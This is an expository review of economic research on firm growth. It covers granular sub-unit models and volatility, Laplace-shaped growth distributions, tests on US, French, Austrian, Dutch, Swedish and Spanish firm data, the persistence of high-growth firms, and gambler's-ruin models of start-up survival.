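In this model, shocks to a product are independent from year to year, and firms gain new products in proportion to the number they already have, so every firm has the same expected growth rate. The expected autocorrelation of growth rates is zero, even though some firms end up far larger than others.

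### Why concentration determines volatility

Two other sub-unit models also assume that a few large parts dominate a firm. The physicists Wyart and Bouchaud proposed one in 2003, and the economist Xavier Gabaix proposed the other in 2011, originally to explain why national output fluctuates so much even though a country has so many firms. *Revisiting Granular Models of Firm Growth* (Moran, Secchi and Bouchaud, 2024) puts both into one framework.

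Let a firm of size S consist of K sub-units, with sizes s₁, s₂ and so on, and let w_j = s_j / S be the share of sub-unit j. In one year each sub-unit changes by a proportion σ₀ × η_j, where the shocks η_j are independent with mean zero and variance one. The firm's proportional growth is the average of these changes, weighted by share:

g = σ₀ × (w₁η₁ + w₂η₂ + … + w_K η_K).

Variances of independent terms add, and multiplying a term by w multiplies its variance by w². Therefore

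Var(g) = σ₀² × (w₁² + w₂² + … + w_K²) = σ₀² × H.

H is the Herfindahl index, the sum of squared shares, which economists also use to measure market concentration. A firm with 100 equal products has H = 100 × 0.01² = 0.01, so its volatility is √0.01, or 10%, of a single product's. If one product brings in half of the sales and the other 99 share the rest equally, H is about 0.25, and the firm is about 50% as volatile as a single product, the same as a firm with four equal products.

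Gabaix's model assumes that sub-unit sizes follow a Pareto distribution, in which the probability that a sub-unit is larger than s is proportional to s^(−μ), with μ between 1 and 2. The largest of K sub-units then has a size of roughly K^(1/μ), while the firm's total size is proportional to K. The share of the largest sub-unit therefore shrinks only as K^(1/μ − 1), and it largely determines √H. A typical firm's volatility falls with size as

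σ(S) ∝ S^(−β), with β = 1 − 1/μ.

Setting μ = 1.25 gives β = 0.2, the value found in studies of US listed manufacturers. Wyart and Bouchaud add that the number of sub-units also follows a Pareto distribution. Some very large firms then consist of only a few sub-units and are almost as volatile as a single sub-unit. As in Fu's model, independent shocks imply that growth is not autocorrelated.

### Growth by large jumps

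Arata keeps Gibrat's assumption that growth is independent from one moment to the next but allows individual shocks to be large. The only process that satisfies this assumption and gives annual growth rates a Laplace distribution is the variance gamma process, which moves entirely by sudden jumps up and down.

The width a of the Laplace distribution determines how often jumps of each size occur. Upward jumps larger than x arrive at an average yearly rate of

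rate(x) = ∫ exp(−u/a) / u du, taken from x to infinity,

and downward jumps of the same size are equally frequent. Among 27,276 Japanese manufacturers in 2003, a was 0.0965. At that value, a firm has an upward jump of more than 0.025 about once a year and one of more than 0.1 about once in five years. A jump of more than 0.3 would come about once in 90 years. Heavier tails than the Laplace's imply that the largest jumps are more frequent still.

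This conclusion assumes that shocks within a year are independent, which annual data cannot confirm. Bottazzi and Secchi's model drops that assumption and produces the same Laplace distribution from many small shocks that arrive in clusters. Volatility that is high in some years and low in others could also produce it. Arata's result therefore shows that growth must involve either jumps or some form of dependence. Arata mentions hit products, radical innovations and investment in large steps as possible jumps, but does not choose among them. The jumps are probably not just acquisitions, because the tent shape remains among listed Japanese companies whose accounts covered the same businesses throughout.

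Arata also tested whether the tent comes merely from mixing stable and volatile firms. For six Japanese manufacturing sectors, Arata subtracted each firm's average growth over 11 years and divided the result by the firm's standard deviation. If each firm's growth rates followed a normal distribution with its own width, the rescaled rates would be consistent with a normal distribution. Tests reject a normal distribution in all six sectors. They also reject an exact Laplace distribution in five of the six, but the best-fitting values of the shape parameter b, between 1.04 and 1.29, are much closer to the Laplace value of 1 than to the normal value of 2. When Arata repeated the tests for 64 narrower industries, all four test statistics rejected the normal distribution in 48 of them, while none rejected the Laplace in 39. Individual firms thus seem to go through large jumps. However, rescaling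 removes only lasting differences in volatility, so it cannot distinguish rare jumps from unusually turbulent years.

### A test on 24,233 American companies

The sub-unit models have had the most demanding test, and one of their inventors took part in it. Moran and colleagues used quarterly sales of 24,233 listed US companies between 1961 and 2020, which gave them over a million annual growth rates. In about one in a thousand of these, sales rose or fell by a factor of more than 150, presumably because the company had almost no sales at the start or end of the year.

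The data contain no information on products or divisions, so the test relies indirectly on the link between volatility and concentration. If a company's volatility is σ₀√H, where H measures the concentration of its sales, then the distribution of volatilities among companies of similar size shows how concentrated their sales would have to be. Moran and colleagues estimated each company's volatility from its own history and sorted the companies into 25 size classes. Average volatility falls from 1.218 in the smallest class to 0.219 in the largest, with the familiar exponent of β = 0.20. In the sub-unit models, this implies μ = 1.25.

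The same μ should describe how common unusually volatile companies are. Moran and colleagues divided each company's volatility by the average for its size class. The 25 distributions then nearly coincide, as the models predict, but their tail has an exponent of about 4.6 instead of 1.25. In a pure power law with exponent 1.25, the number of companies with ten times the average volatility would be 13% of the number with twice the average. With exponent 4.6, it would be 0.06%. There are far too few extremely volatile companies for the models to be right. Choosing a different μ can't fix this, because if μ were 4.6, sub-unit sizes would be too equal to slow diversification, and volatility would fall as S^(−0.5).

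A related test measures how the averages of higher powers of volatility decline with company size. Squaring volatilities or raising them to the fourth power gives more weight to the most volatile companies. In the sub-unit models, these are poorly diversified giants whose volatility doesn't fall with size, so the averages of all the higher powers should decline equally slowly. Without such giants, the average of each higher power would decline faster than the one before. The data are closer to the second pattern.

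| Average of | Exponent in the sub-unit models | Exponent without poorly diversified giants | Measured exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volatility | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.20 |
| Volatility squared | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.39 |
| Volatility cubed | −0.2 | −0.6 | −0.51 |
| Volatility to the fourth power | −0.2 | −0.8 | −0.58 |

The models also fail a test in which Moran and colleagues rescaled growth rates by each company's own volatility. They left the growth rate being rescaled out of the volatility estimate, since a huge change would otherwise inflate the estimate and look smaller after rescaling. The models predict that the rescaled growth rates will be normally distributed, at least in large companies with many sub-units. About 90% of them fall in a range where the distribution looks normal, but the tails beyond it remain heavy. That share falls from about 95% in the smallest size class to 84% in the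 largest. If the models failed only because ordinary companies have too few sub-units for the averaging to work, the largest companies should come closest to a normal distribution.

Differences in volatility between companies still explain a good deal. When Moran and colleagues drew normal growth rates using the companies' measured volatilities, the pooled distribution looked much like the real one, including its sharp peak. The match was much worse when they used only the average volatility for each size. These companies do include the mixture of stable and volatile firms that could explain the tent shape, but the mixture is not a full explanation, because a typical company's own history also has more extreme years than a normal distribution would produce.

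The companies' histories are also evidence against models in which growth is independent from year to year. Growth rates over two, three or four years have lighter tails than annual rates, but not as light as they would be if annual rates were independent. Moran and colleagues attribute this to persistently good or bad periods, or to persistently volatile ones. Good or bad periods would make the direction of growth predictable, while volatile periods would mean only that a company with a large change this year is likely to have another, in either direction.

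This evidence is limited by noisy estimates of each company's volatility. The average company has 46 growth rates, but these overlap and represent only about 12 years because the researchers measured annual growth every quarter. Short histories are unlikely to explain the results, which were nearly the same among companies with at least 20 growth rates. Another limit is that the test applies most directly to the models of Gabaix and of Wyart and Bouchaud. Moran and colleagues think models like Fu's reproduce the shape of the growth distribution but not the relation between size and volatility, whereas Fu and colleagues claimed their model reproduces both.

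### Shocks that hit a whole firm

Moran and colleagues suspect that the models go wrong by treating sub-units as independent. They propose that sub-units become more correlated as a company grows, and mention preliminary evidence that larger companies' sales follow the economy more closely.

Such correlation must be small, though. If every pair of sub-units has correlation r, a company cannot be less volatile than σ₀√r, however well diversified it is. The largest listed companies are only 18% as volatile as the smallest, so if the smallest are as volatile as single sub-units, r can be at most 0.18², or about 0.03. A correlation that rises from zero to 0.03 could explain why volatility stops falling among the largest companies. It is less clear that it could explain their heavy tails, unless the shared shocks are rare and very large.

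Hillairet, Lopez and Sopgoui (2026), in *A stochastic SIR model for cyber contagion*, extend the framework of Moran and colleagues to include shared shocks of this kind, in order to estimate insurance losses from cyberattacks. The revenues of a firm's sub-units are correlated even in ordinary times, and an infected sub-unit can infect the others. An attack removes a random fraction of a sub-unit's revenue until it recovers. Because these losses reverse, unlike the jumps in Arata's model, a sharp gain tends to follow a sharp loss, and growth is negatively autocorrelated. Hillairet and colleagues calibrated the model to the LockBit ransomware attacks of May to July 2024 and a portfolio of 2,929 firms in the Paris region. They do not try to resolve the sub-unit model's conflict with the data on volatility. Their paper shows how to model shocks that spread through a firm, but not whether such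 shocks are common enough to explain the tails.

### Heavy tails without better firms

None of these models explains all the evidence, but they show that heavy tails can arise without any firm being better or more ambitious than the rest. They can arise even in organizations without products, profits or managers. In *Fat-tailed fluctuations in the size of organizations*, Mondani, Holme and Liljeros (2014) simulated people who belong to organizations and know one another. At each step, a randomly chosen person picks an organization with probability proportional to the number of their contacts in it, counting themselves. All organizations follow the same rule, and none is inherently more attractive than another. Their growth rates still follow a Laplace distribution in every size class, and larger organizations are less volatile. The pattern also appears when everyone has a similar number of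 contacts, so it does not depend on a few very popular people.

Mondani and colleagues then varied how strongly people follow their contacts. Membership is random if people ignore their contacts, and one organization quickly dominates if they follow the majority closely enough. The realistic pattern appears between these extremes. The fastest-growing organization in such a simulation has no special quality that explains its success, although an observer who saw only that organization might look for one.

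We also can't conclude that real firms are identical. In a variant of Bottazzi and Secchi's model, 10% of firms seek growth and therefore take up an average of 30 opportunities a year, while other firms average 20. Each opportunity adds 0.001 to log size on average, with a standard deviation of 0.04, so log size grows by an average of 0.03 a year for growth-seekers and 0.02 for the others. Doubling and halving in size in a given year are each more than two and a half times as likely for growth-seekers as for other firms. Growth-seekers account for nearly a quarter of all doublings.

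Yet the tent-shaped distribution of growth rates would look almost the same without them. Pooling the two groups raises the kurtosis by only about 2% compared with a population of identical firms, much less than kurtosis varies between real samples.

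## Does last year's growth predict this year's?

Researchers can learn little about lasting differences between firms from a single year's growth rates, so they follow the same firms over time. If lasting differences make some firms grow faster than others, firms that grew fast last year should tend to grow fast again this year.

The usual test is a regression on a panel, a dataset that records the same firms in several years:

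g(t) = α + γ × ln S(t) + β × g(t−1) + ε(t).

Here g(t) is a firm's growth from year t to year t+1, S(t) is its size in year t, and ε(t) is the part of growth the equation doesn't explain. The coefficient β measures how growth differs between firms of the same current size that grew at different rates last year. If growth rates are equally spread in both years and size matters little, β is close to the autocorrelation. The equation includes size because small firms may grow faster than large ones, and a firm that has just grown is larger than before. Without the size term, β would include part of the effect of size.

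### Averages, medians and extremes

Least squares, the standard way to estimate such an equation, finds the line that minimizes the sum of squared gaps between the line and the data. Squaring makes a gap of 1.0 count a hundred times as much as a gap of 0.1, so a few firms can determine the result when growth rates have heavy tails.

Suppose nine firms grew last year at rates from −0.20 to 0.20, in steps of 0.05, and each firm's growth rate this year is 0.1 times last year's. A tenth firm grew by 0.50 last year and shrinks by 0.50 this year. Least squares gives a slope of −0.56, although nine of the ten firms fit a slope of 0.1 perfectly. Median regression, which minimizes the sum of absolute rather than squared errors, gives a slope of 0.1.

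Median regression is less robust to extreme values of last year's growth than to extreme values of this year's, because a firm whose growth last year was far from the others' still strongly affects the slope. Least squares remains useful because it estimates average growth, which matters more than the typical firm's growth for how much a group of firms expands in total.

Quantile regression extends the idea to other parts of the distribution. To estimate the line for the quantile θ, it gives each gap u between a firm and the line the penalty

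ρ(u) = θ × u if the firm is above the line, and (1 − θ) × |u| if it is below.

At θ = 0.5 this is median regression. At θ = 0.9, a firm above the line gets nine times the weight of one equally far below it, so about 90% of firms fall below the line. The slope then measures how the cutoff for the top tenth changes with last year's growth. If the slope is −0.2, the cutoff is 0.10 lower among firms that grew by 0.50 last year than among firms of the same size with zero growth. This could happen because fast growers rarely repeat their growth or because firms that shrank often rebound, and a single straight line cannot distinguish between these explanations.

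### Conflicting estimates

Early studies found considerable persistence in growth over long periods. *A Closer Look at Serial Growth Rate Correlation* (Coad, 2006) reviews them, and the highest estimates come from growth measured over four to six years. Ijiri and Simon found an autocorrelation of 0.33 among large US firms in 1967, and Singh and Whittington found about 0.30 among UK firms. Two later studies of the same kind found much less persistence.

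Even a correlation of 0.3 between successive five-year periods means that growth in one period accounts for only 9% of the variance in the next. Yet 0.3 is hard to reconcile with annual data. If years were linked only through the effect of last year's growth on this year's, the yearly autocorrelation would have to be about 0.65. Small lasting differences between firms could produce the same five-year correlation with a yearly autocorrelation of only about 0.08.

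The sign of the autocorrelation in annual growth rates varies between studies. It was positive among listed UK companies, German manufacturers, Austrian farms, drug companies and US manufacturers. It was negative among listed Japanese companies, Italian and French manufacturers, and another sample of German firms. It was not significant among German start-ups, American car makers and other samples of Italian manufacturers. Coad suspected that no single coefficient applies to all firms, and that results differed because the samples contained different mixes of small and large firms.

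### Small and large manufacturers in France

To test this, Coad followed 10,000 French manufacturers from 1996 to 2002. They came from a database of firms with at least 20 employees, and the median firm had about 45. He dropped firms that had merged or changed structure, so that the growth rates would reflect expansion from within.

In these data, the estimated relationship between last year's growth and this year's depends heavily on the regression method. For sales growth in the last three years, least squares gives coefficients between −0.21 and −0.25, whereas median regression gives about −0.05 in each year. For employment growth, least squares gives about −0.11, and median regression gives between 0.00 and 0.01. The typical firm's growth is therefore almost unrelated to its growth the year before, while firms with extreme growth rates often reverse direction.

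Coad then divided the firms into ten equal groups by 1996 sales and ran quantile regressions on each group. The table shows his results for the groups with the smallest and largest firms, along with later results for Austrian service firms.

| Firms | Size measure | Slope at the 10% quantile | Slope at the median | Slope at the 90% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French manufacturers, smallest tenth | Sales | −0.17 | −0.08 | −0.14 |
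| French manufacturers, largest tenth | Sales | 0.07 | 0.06 | −0.01 |
| French manufacturers, smallest tenth | Employees | −0.18 | 0.00 | −0.09 |
| French manufacturers, largest tenth | Employees | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Austrian services, 1–9 employees | Employees | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.33 |
| Austrian services, 10–49 employees | Employees | −0.12 | −0.01 | 0.06 |
| Austrian services, 50–99 employees | Employees | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
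| Austrian services, 100 or more employees | Employees | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.23 |

Among the smallest French firms, the slopes are most negative at the extremes. If one of these firms has an exceptionally good year for sales, it probably did worse than average the year before. The largest tenth of firms show some persistence instead, more in employment than in sales. The median slope for employment rises sharply only among the largest firms, from 0.01 in the eighth size group to 0.07 in the ninth and 0.19 in the tenth.

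Employment growth may be more persistent than sales growth because large firms take several years to adjust their staff to a change in sales. If so, part of the 0.19 for employment reflects slow hiring and firing, and only the smaller figure for sales is evidence that success continues.

Sorting firms by their size in a single year can mislead. A medium-sized firm that had a bad year in 1996 would be grouped with small firms, and its recovery would look like the growth of a small firm. Coad therefore repeated the analysis with firms sorted by average number of employees over all seven years. The median slope for employment in the largest group was still 0.18. Results were similar in individual years, and in most of 20 industries the slopes were again more negative at the extremes than near the median.

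Annual data may show growth persisting in large firms and reversing in small ones because their expansions take different amounts of time, so Coad does not conclude that growth itself causes more growth in large firms and less in small ones. A workshop might finish an expansion in a few months and then pause, while a car maker needs several years to build and staff a plant. Annual data would show the workshop's pause as a reversal and the car maker's construction as persistence. Coad's model, in which resources come in lumps, fits the pause but not the persistence.

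### Austria, the Netherlands and Sweden

The French data exclude firms with fewer than 20 employees, which are most businesses. In *On the Autocorrelation of Growth Rates*, Coad and Hölzl (2008) used social security records for Austrian hotels and restaurants, financial firms, and real estate and business services from 1975 to 2004. About 93% of the observations are of firms with one to nine employees. The Austrian figures in the table are for 1995 to 2004, but the results for the two earlier decades are similar. In all three decades, the slope at the 90% quantile is between −0.33 and −0.39 for the smallest firms and between 0.16 and 0.23 for the largest.

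Tiny firms can show strong reversals in growth for trivial reasons. If one of a café's three waiters leaves in December and the replacement starts in February, a count at the end of each year records a growth rate of −0.41 followed by one of 0.41, even though the café's prospects haven't changed. Coad and Hölzl give another reason for reversals. Hiring has fixed costs, so a small firm that has just paid them will wait before it expands again.

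Among Austrian firms with at least 100 employees, growth last year raises the cutoff for the top tenth of this year's growth rates but hardly changes the cutoff for the bottom tenth. A firm that grew last year is therefore more likely than others to have another very good year, but about as likely to have a very bad one. Growth two years earlier also raises the top-tenth cutoff (the 90% quantile), with a slope of 0.13.

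Dutch data do not show the same persistence among large firms. Capasso, Cefis and Sapio (2010), in *Framing the empirical findings on firm growth*, studied every manufacturer registered in the Netherlands from 1994 to 2004, including self-employed people without staff. They regressed the logarithm of size on its values one and two years earlier:

ln S(t+1) = ω + (c + ρ) × ln S(t) − c × ρ × ln S(t−1) + υ(t).

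Under Gibrat's law c is 1, and subtracting ln S(t) from both sides turns the equation into a regression of growth on last year's growth with slope ρ. Most estimates of ρ are close to zero, and the rest are clearly negative. The same is true of the largest size class, firms with at least 200 employees.

Capasso and colleagues also found a problem with median regression, because the median Dutch firm does not change size. Among firms with 5, 10, 20 or 50 employees, the median number of employees is the same one and even two years later. Among firms with 5 or 10 employees, at least the middle half stay the same size for a year. A median coefficient of zero then shows only that most firms did not change size, not whether those that did kept changing. In Austria, too, about 65% of firms with one to nine employees stay the same size from one year to the next. Employment coefficients for small firms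 are therefore weak evidence about growth, and the slopes at the extremes matter more.

Age might matter as well as size, since a new firm has to reach a workable scale quickly. In *Bursting into life*, Coad, Daunfeldt and Halvarsson (2017) examined the sales of 157,439 Swedish limited liability companies in 2008, after removing firms involved in mergers or acquisitions. The median coefficient for all the firms is 0.004. When the researchers let it vary with age, it is about 0.02 for the youngest firms, reaches zero at about 15 years, and falls to about −0.035 at 40.

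These effects are statistically significant but tiny. A one-year-old firm that grew by 0.50 last year would grow by about 0.01 more this year than a similar firm that did not grow. The regression's measure of fit, which compares its absolute errors with those from predicting the same median for every firm, is about 0.001 on a scale from zero to one. The age pattern also varies from year to year. *Bursting into life* reports in its notes that growth was negatively autocorrelated at ages 16 to 21 in 2008 but at ages 9 to 13 in 2002. In 2001, only two-year-old firms had positive autocorrelation.

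Coad and colleagues also found that young firms are overrepresented among those that grew two years in a row, but this is weaker evidence for persistence than it seems. Firms under five years old grew by 0.068 on average in 2008, while those aged 40 or more shrank by 0.017. A group with higher average growth will have a larger share of firms with two good years in a row, even if each firm's growth is independent from year to year.

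### What can create or hide persistence

Errors in recorded size make growth seem to reverse. If a clerk records sales as too high one year, growth into that year looks too high and growth out of it looks too low. Let e(t) be the error in the recorded logarithm of size, independent from year to year, with standard deviation σ_e. Recorded growth is then

recorded g(t) = true g(t) + e(t+1) − e(t).

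The error e(t+1) enters this year's growth with a plus sign and next year's with a minus sign, so the covariance between the two is −σ_e². Each growth rate contains two errors, which adds 2σ_e² to its variance. If true growth is independent from year to year with standard deviation σ_g, the recorded autocorrelation is

−σ_e² / (σ_g² + 2σ_e²).

With σ_g = 0.20 and σ_e = 0.05, the slope is −0.0025 / 0.045 = −0.056. Errors of about 5% in recorded sales would therefore produce a slope close to the French median of −0.05, even if true growth had no autocorrelation.

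Coad checked for the worst errors, such as a missing digit that makes sales fall tenfold and then recover, by comparing suspicious cases with the firm's other accounts, and found them consistent. That check would not catch an order that the firm delivered in December but invoiced in January. Real but temporary changes, such as a one-year contract, lower the autocorrelation just as independent errors do. If every change in size were temporary in this way, the autocorrelation would be −0.5. Independent errors and temporary changes therefore cannot explain the positive values among large firms.

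Adding up sales over a calendar year can create positive autocorrelation in growth rates. Suppose a firm's monthly sales rise from 100 to 110 on July 1 and stay there. Its annual sales are 1,200 in the year before, 1,260 in the year of the rise and 1,320 in the year after, so a single jump produces growth of about 5% in two successive years. If monthly sales followed the simplest form of Gibrat's law, with modest independent changes each month, annual sales growth would have an autocorrelation of about 0.25. Counting employees on a fixed date each year avoids this problem. For sales, an autocorrelation estimate near zero means that some reversal must be offsetting the effect of adding up the months.

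Coad also measured sales growth over longer periods. The median coefficient was negative in annual data, but between 0.00 and 0.03 over two years and 0.01 over three. Claims about persistence therefore only make sense for a stated period, and evidence that growth reverses after one year does not show that firms return to some natural size.

Short panels create another kind of spurious reversal when researchers subtract each firm's average growth from its yearly growth rates to remove lasting differences between firms. Each firm's adjusted rates must sum to zero, so a high value in one year forces the others down. If a firm has T independent growth rates, the correlation between any two adjusted rates is −1 / (T − 1). The French panel has six growth rates per firm, so this method would give −0.2 even if growth were purely random. Coad avoided this problem by not subtracting firm averages,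 but his coefficients therefore combine lasting differences with the after-effects of earlier growth. This is useful for studying selection, because a lasting disposition to grow would be one of those differences.

Closures also remove evidence, because the French panel includes only firms that operated throughout the seven years. Suppose ten firms each lose a third of their sales in one year, after which five recover and five keep shrinking until they close. Only the five recoveries remain in the data, so decline looks temporary. This probably exaggerates reversal most among small firms, which close more often. The Austrian panel keeps firms until they disappear, but the closure has no growth rate, and firms with fewer than two growth rates drop out of the regressions.

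Sample selection can also exaggerate persistence among young firms. An earlier study found positive autocorrelation in firms under five years old but cautioned that its data might overrepresent the fast-growing ones. The Swedish data reduce this problem because they cover all limited liability companies from their first year. But a firm must still survive long enough to have two growth rates, and Coad and colleagues cite evidence that about half of new firms close within three years.

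### How little last year's growth helps

For most firms, last year's growth is almost useless for predicting this year's. If growth has an autocorrelation of r, using last year's figure multiplies the typical forecast error by √(1 − r²), compared with simply predicting average growth. This reduces the error by less than 2% at an autocorrelation of 0.19, the highest median value for the French manufacturers, and by about 0.1% at −0.05. Large firms are a partial exception, because the French and Austrian estimates for them are positive, though the Dutch ones are not. Even the highest of these estimates leave nearly all of the variation in growth unexplained.

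Even with persistence this low, growth-seekers would keep most of what they gain in a single boom. At an autocorrelation of −0.05, a gain of 0.10 would eventually shrink to about 0.095, and at 0.19 it would grow to about 0.12.

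## Tracking fast growers and new firms over time

A correlation near zero across all firms could hide a small group that grows fast repeatedly. To look for such a group, researchers sort firms into categories by their growth in one period, then count how many from each category fall into each category in the next. These counts form a transition table. Dividing each row by its total gives transition probabilities, the chances of moving from one growth category to another.

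Suppose 10,000 firms survive two three-year periods, and the fastest-growing 1% in each period count as high-growth firms. If growth in the two periods is independent and all firms have the same prospects, the expected counts are as follows.

| First period | Top 1% in second period | Other 99% in second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 1 | 99 | 100 |
| Other 99% | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |

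A fast grower has a 1% chance of growing fast again, the same as any other firm. One firm in 10,000 would grow fast twice in a row by luck.

### One-hit wonders in Sweden

In *Are high-growth firms one-hit wonders?*, Daunfeldt and Halvarsson (2015) applied this method to 432,689 observations of Swedish firms between 1998 and 2008. They defined high-growth firms as the 1% with the largest log change in employment over a three-year period. These firms were very unlikely to repeat their performance. On average, they had shrunk over the previous three years, so some of their growth was recovery.

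Daunfeldt, Elert and Johansson (2013), in *The Economic Contribution of High-Growth Firms*, studied a similar population, all Swedish limited companies active between 1997 and 2010. Of the firms in the top 1% by relative employment growth, 1.49% were in the top 1% again in the next period. That is higher than the 1% expected by chance, but more than 98% of fast growers still did not repeat.

Even the excess doesn't require a lasting ability to grow. Suppose a third of firms are so stable that they never reach the top 1%, while the rest are volatile, shrink as often as they grow, and have equal and independent chances of reaching it in every period. Each volatile firm then has a 1.5% chance of reaching the top 1%, whether or not it has done so before, so the repeat rate is 1.5%.

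*The dynamics of high-growth firms*, a report for the Swedish government agency Growth Analysis, found that firms' growth over three years was negatively correlated with their growth over the previous three, most strongly among fast growers. Yet fast growers were more likely than most other firms to grow again, though less quickly than before. Both can be true because most firms barely change size. If 45% of former fast growers gain 0.2, another 45% lose 0.4 and the rest stay the same, the group shrinks by 0.09 on average, even though it has a larger share of growing firms than a group in which most firms stay the same size.

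### How the definition changes the answer

Daunfeldt and colleagues found a far higher repeat rate among fast-growing Swedish firms when they ranked firms by the number of jobs added instead of by percentage growth. Erhardt (2017), in *Who persistently creates jobs?*, reports the rates as 31.67% for absolute growth and 1.49% for relative growth. One might conclude from the 31.67% rate that nearly a third of fast growers have found a lasting way to grow.

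But 1% is the wrong benchmark for absolute growth, because large firms are much more likely to add many jobs. Suppose that 9,700 of 10,000 firms have 10 employees, the other 300 have 1,000, and all follow Gibrat's law with independent growth rates. A large firm that grows by 15% adds 150 jobs, which a small firm could match only by growing sixteenfold. The 100 firms that add the most jobs will therefore nearly all be large. Each large firm has about a one-in-three chance of being among them in every period, so about a third of the top 100 repeat from one period to the next, even though growth is random. The Swedish figure of 31.67% could therefore arise solely because large firms tend to stay large.

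The two definitions also pick out mostly different firms. In the Swedish data, the top 1% by absolute employment growth had 558 employees on average and the top 1% by relative growth had 119, while the average firm had 13. Membership of the two groups has a correlation of 0.21, so about one in five firms in one group is also in the other. For sales, the overlap is about one in ten. Fast growth in employment is barely associated with fast growth in productivity. About 3% of the firms with the fastest relative growth in one were also among the fastest in the other, close to the 1% expected by chance.

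Lowering the cutoff makes high growth less exceptional. Daunfeldt and colleagues found that a top-10% definition over seven years included firms that had added only four employees. The OECD instead recommends counting firms that start with at least ten employees and grow by more than 20% a year for three years, or about 73% in total. That rule excludes almost 95% of surviving Swedish firms and about 40% of the new private jobs created from 2005 to 2008. More firms also meet it in a boom than in a recession, so there is no fixed benchmark for judging how often firms repeat their high growth. If 2% of eligible firms qualified, a repeat rate of 5% would indicate persistence, but if 5% qualified, it would be what chance alone would produce.

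A fast grower's later size matters more for selection than whether it grows fast again, because a single jump can permanently raise a firm's share of employment. Erhardt studied private firms in Bulgaria over three successive three-year periods from 2001 to 2010 and found that firms with high absolute growth had the greatest potential to create jobs in later periods. Firms with high relative growth tended to do worse than other firms unless the definition of a fast grower set a minimum size. Counting closures also changed the results considerably. Erhardt cites research from New Zealand in which fast growers closed at up to four times the rate of other firms, while those that survived continued to grow moderately. A transition table that leaves out closures would show only the survivors' moderate growth.

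### Repeated episodes in Austria and Spain

Hölzl's work on Austria, which Erhardt reviews, is more favorable to fast growers. Using the OECD definition and a related one, Hölzl found that fast growers continued to grow on average after their high-growth period, though few kept up the earlier pace. Small fast growers grew faster than large ones. Hölzl followed the firms for three and nine years and checked the results by comparing the fast growers with matched firms that had looked similarly likely to grow fast.

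Swedish and Austrian fast growers thus usually fare differently after their fast growth. The OECD definition's minimum of ten employees excludes tiny firms whose growth often reverses. But leaving out the smallest firms would not remove the difference, because Daunfeldt and Halvarsson found the strongest reversals among medium and large fast growers.

Esteve-Pérez, Pieri and Rodriguez (2020), in *One swallow does not make a summer*, followed Spanish manufacturers with more than ten employees from 1991 to 2015, about 2,000 of them in a typical year. They classified each year of a firm's life as high-growth or not and studied how long each run of high-growth years lasted. About half of the firms had at least one run, but few had a second. Three quarters of the runs ended after one year. The rest became less likely to end with each additional year.

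Chance alone could give half of all firms an episode. If a random 7% of firms had high growth each year, 52% (1 − 0.93^10) would have at least one high-growth year in a decade. But only 7% of those firms would have high growth again the next year, whereas 25% of the Spanish episodes continued. If a random 25% of firms had high growth each year instead, 94% of those followed for a decade would have had an episode, far more than half. So high growth in Spain seems to continue from one year to the next more often than it would by chance.

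The falling risk that an episode ends could mean that growth makes further growth more likely, but it could also come from sorting. Suppose 90% of episodes belong to firms with a 20% chance of continuing each year, and 10% to firms with a 70% chance. Overall, 25% of episodes continue after the first year, 34% of the remaining ones after the second and 49% after the third. The rate rises because the second type makes up a growing share of the episodes left, even though no firm's own chances change. Esteve-Pérez and colleagues identify two groups, one with fairly long episodes and short gaps between them, and one with short episodes and long gaps. But a firm that had one episode was no more likely than others to have another later, which is evidence against a large group of permanently fast growers.

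Other studies they review have equally mixed results. Among Spanish limited companies from 1996 to 2003, firms that had grown fast were more likely to do so again. Persistent growth was rare among listed US manufacturers from 1959 to 2015, but chance could not fully account for it. In four European countries, firms that grew fast repeatedly did not differ in productivity or finances from those that did so once, and similar traits did not predict repeated high growth among about 23,000 Chinese manufacturers. If a persistent group exists, standard accounts do not show which firms belong to it.

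### Start-ups and the coin toss

Samples of established firms leave out most of the firms that fail. To avoid this, Coad, Frankish and colleagues (2011), in *Growth Paths and Survival Chances*, used the records of Barclays, a British bank, to follow new businesses from their first month. They followed more than 5,000 firms that began trading in the first half of 2004. The bank recorded each firm's sales monthly, as payments into its account, for six years or until the firm closed.

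Coad and colleagues asked whether start-ups follow recognizable growth paths, such as steady expansion or an early spurt followed by a plateau. Earlier studies had sorted firms into three to eight such types, but random growth also produces varied histories, including some with several good years in a row. The researchers therefore recorded whether each firm's growth in each year was above or below the median, and compared the resulting sequences with coin tosses. A fair coin makes all eight possible three-year sequences equally likely, and the start-ups' sequences were also about equally common.

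This test is good at detecting momentum. If above-median growth in one year raised a firm's chance of repeating it the next year from 50% to 53%, about 700 of 5,000 firms would have three such years in a row, compared with the 625 expected by chance. Random variation typically changes that number by only about 23.

This test is much worse at detecting lasting differences between firms. Suppose a tenth of the firms seek growth and have a 60% chance of above-median growth every year, while the others have a 48.9% chance. About 634 firms would then have three good years in a row, which is too close to 625 to tell the difference. But if annual growth rates had a Laplace distribution with a standard deviation of 0.9, about the figure for this bank's start-ups, those odds would correspond to a growth advantage of roughly 0.15 a year. Growth-seekers that survived for ten years would be more than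 four times as large as they would have been without that advantage. Equally common growth paths are therefore evidence against strong momentum, but not against a growth advantage large enough to matter for selection.

### Gambler's ruin

Survival depended less on chance than growth did. Firms that started larger, or had grown more since, were more likely to stay open. Coad and colleagues explain this with a model they call gambler's ruin, in which each firm is a gambler who leaves the table when the chips run out. Luck decides each round, but a gambler with more chips can survive more losses.

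Two gamblers each win or lose one chip on every toss of a fair coin. The first starts with one chip and the second with three. The first is ruined within three rounds by losing immediately (probability 1/2) or by winning once and then losing twice (1/8), a total of 5/8. The second is ruined within three rounds only by losing all three, which has a probability of 1/8. Neither has any skill, and both have the same chance of winning each round they play.

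The survivors can nevertheless look skilled. A gambler who started with one chip and is still playing after three rounds must have won at least two of them, so someone who interviewed only survivors would find only winning records. Survivors hold an average of 2.67 chips, even though the average over everyone who started, including the ruined, is still one.

Levinthal proposed the formal model in 1991 to explain how long organizations survive. As under Gibrat's law, the logarithm of a firm's size, x, changes by an independent random shock each year. In the notation of Coad, Frankish and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting new venture survival and growth*, the shocks have mean μ and standard deviation σ. The firm closes when x falls to a threshold x*. If it starts at a distance d above the threshold, and its size changes continuously with normally distributed shocks, the probability that it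 closes within t years is

F(t) = N[(−d − μt) / (σ√t)] + exp(−2μd / σ²) × N[(−d + μt) / (σ√t)],

where N is the cumulative normal distribution.

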